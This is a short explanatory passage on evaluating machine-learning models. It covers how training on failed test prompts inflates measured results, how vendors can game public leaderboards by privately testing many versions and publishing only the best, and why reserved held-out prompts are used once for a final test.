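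Learning from the test set is a bigger danger. If the team adds examples similar to the failed prompts to the training data, the next checkpoint will do better on those prompts. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the team fixes those 10. The measured failure rate falls to zero, but the rate on new prompts may hardly change. Rerunning the same prompts with new random samples won't reveal this, so the fresh trials have to use new prompts.

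A buyer can face the same problem without knowing it. Zouhar and colleagues cite research which found that private testing can let developers game public leaderboards. If a vendor privately tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result, the buyer can't correct for the selection because the vendor doesn't disclose how many versions it tested.

The usual protection is to reserve some prompts at the start, keep them away from the people who train the model, and use them once, to test the final choice. If the model fails and the team uses those results in further training, the reserved prompts become part of the development set, and the next final test needs new ones.
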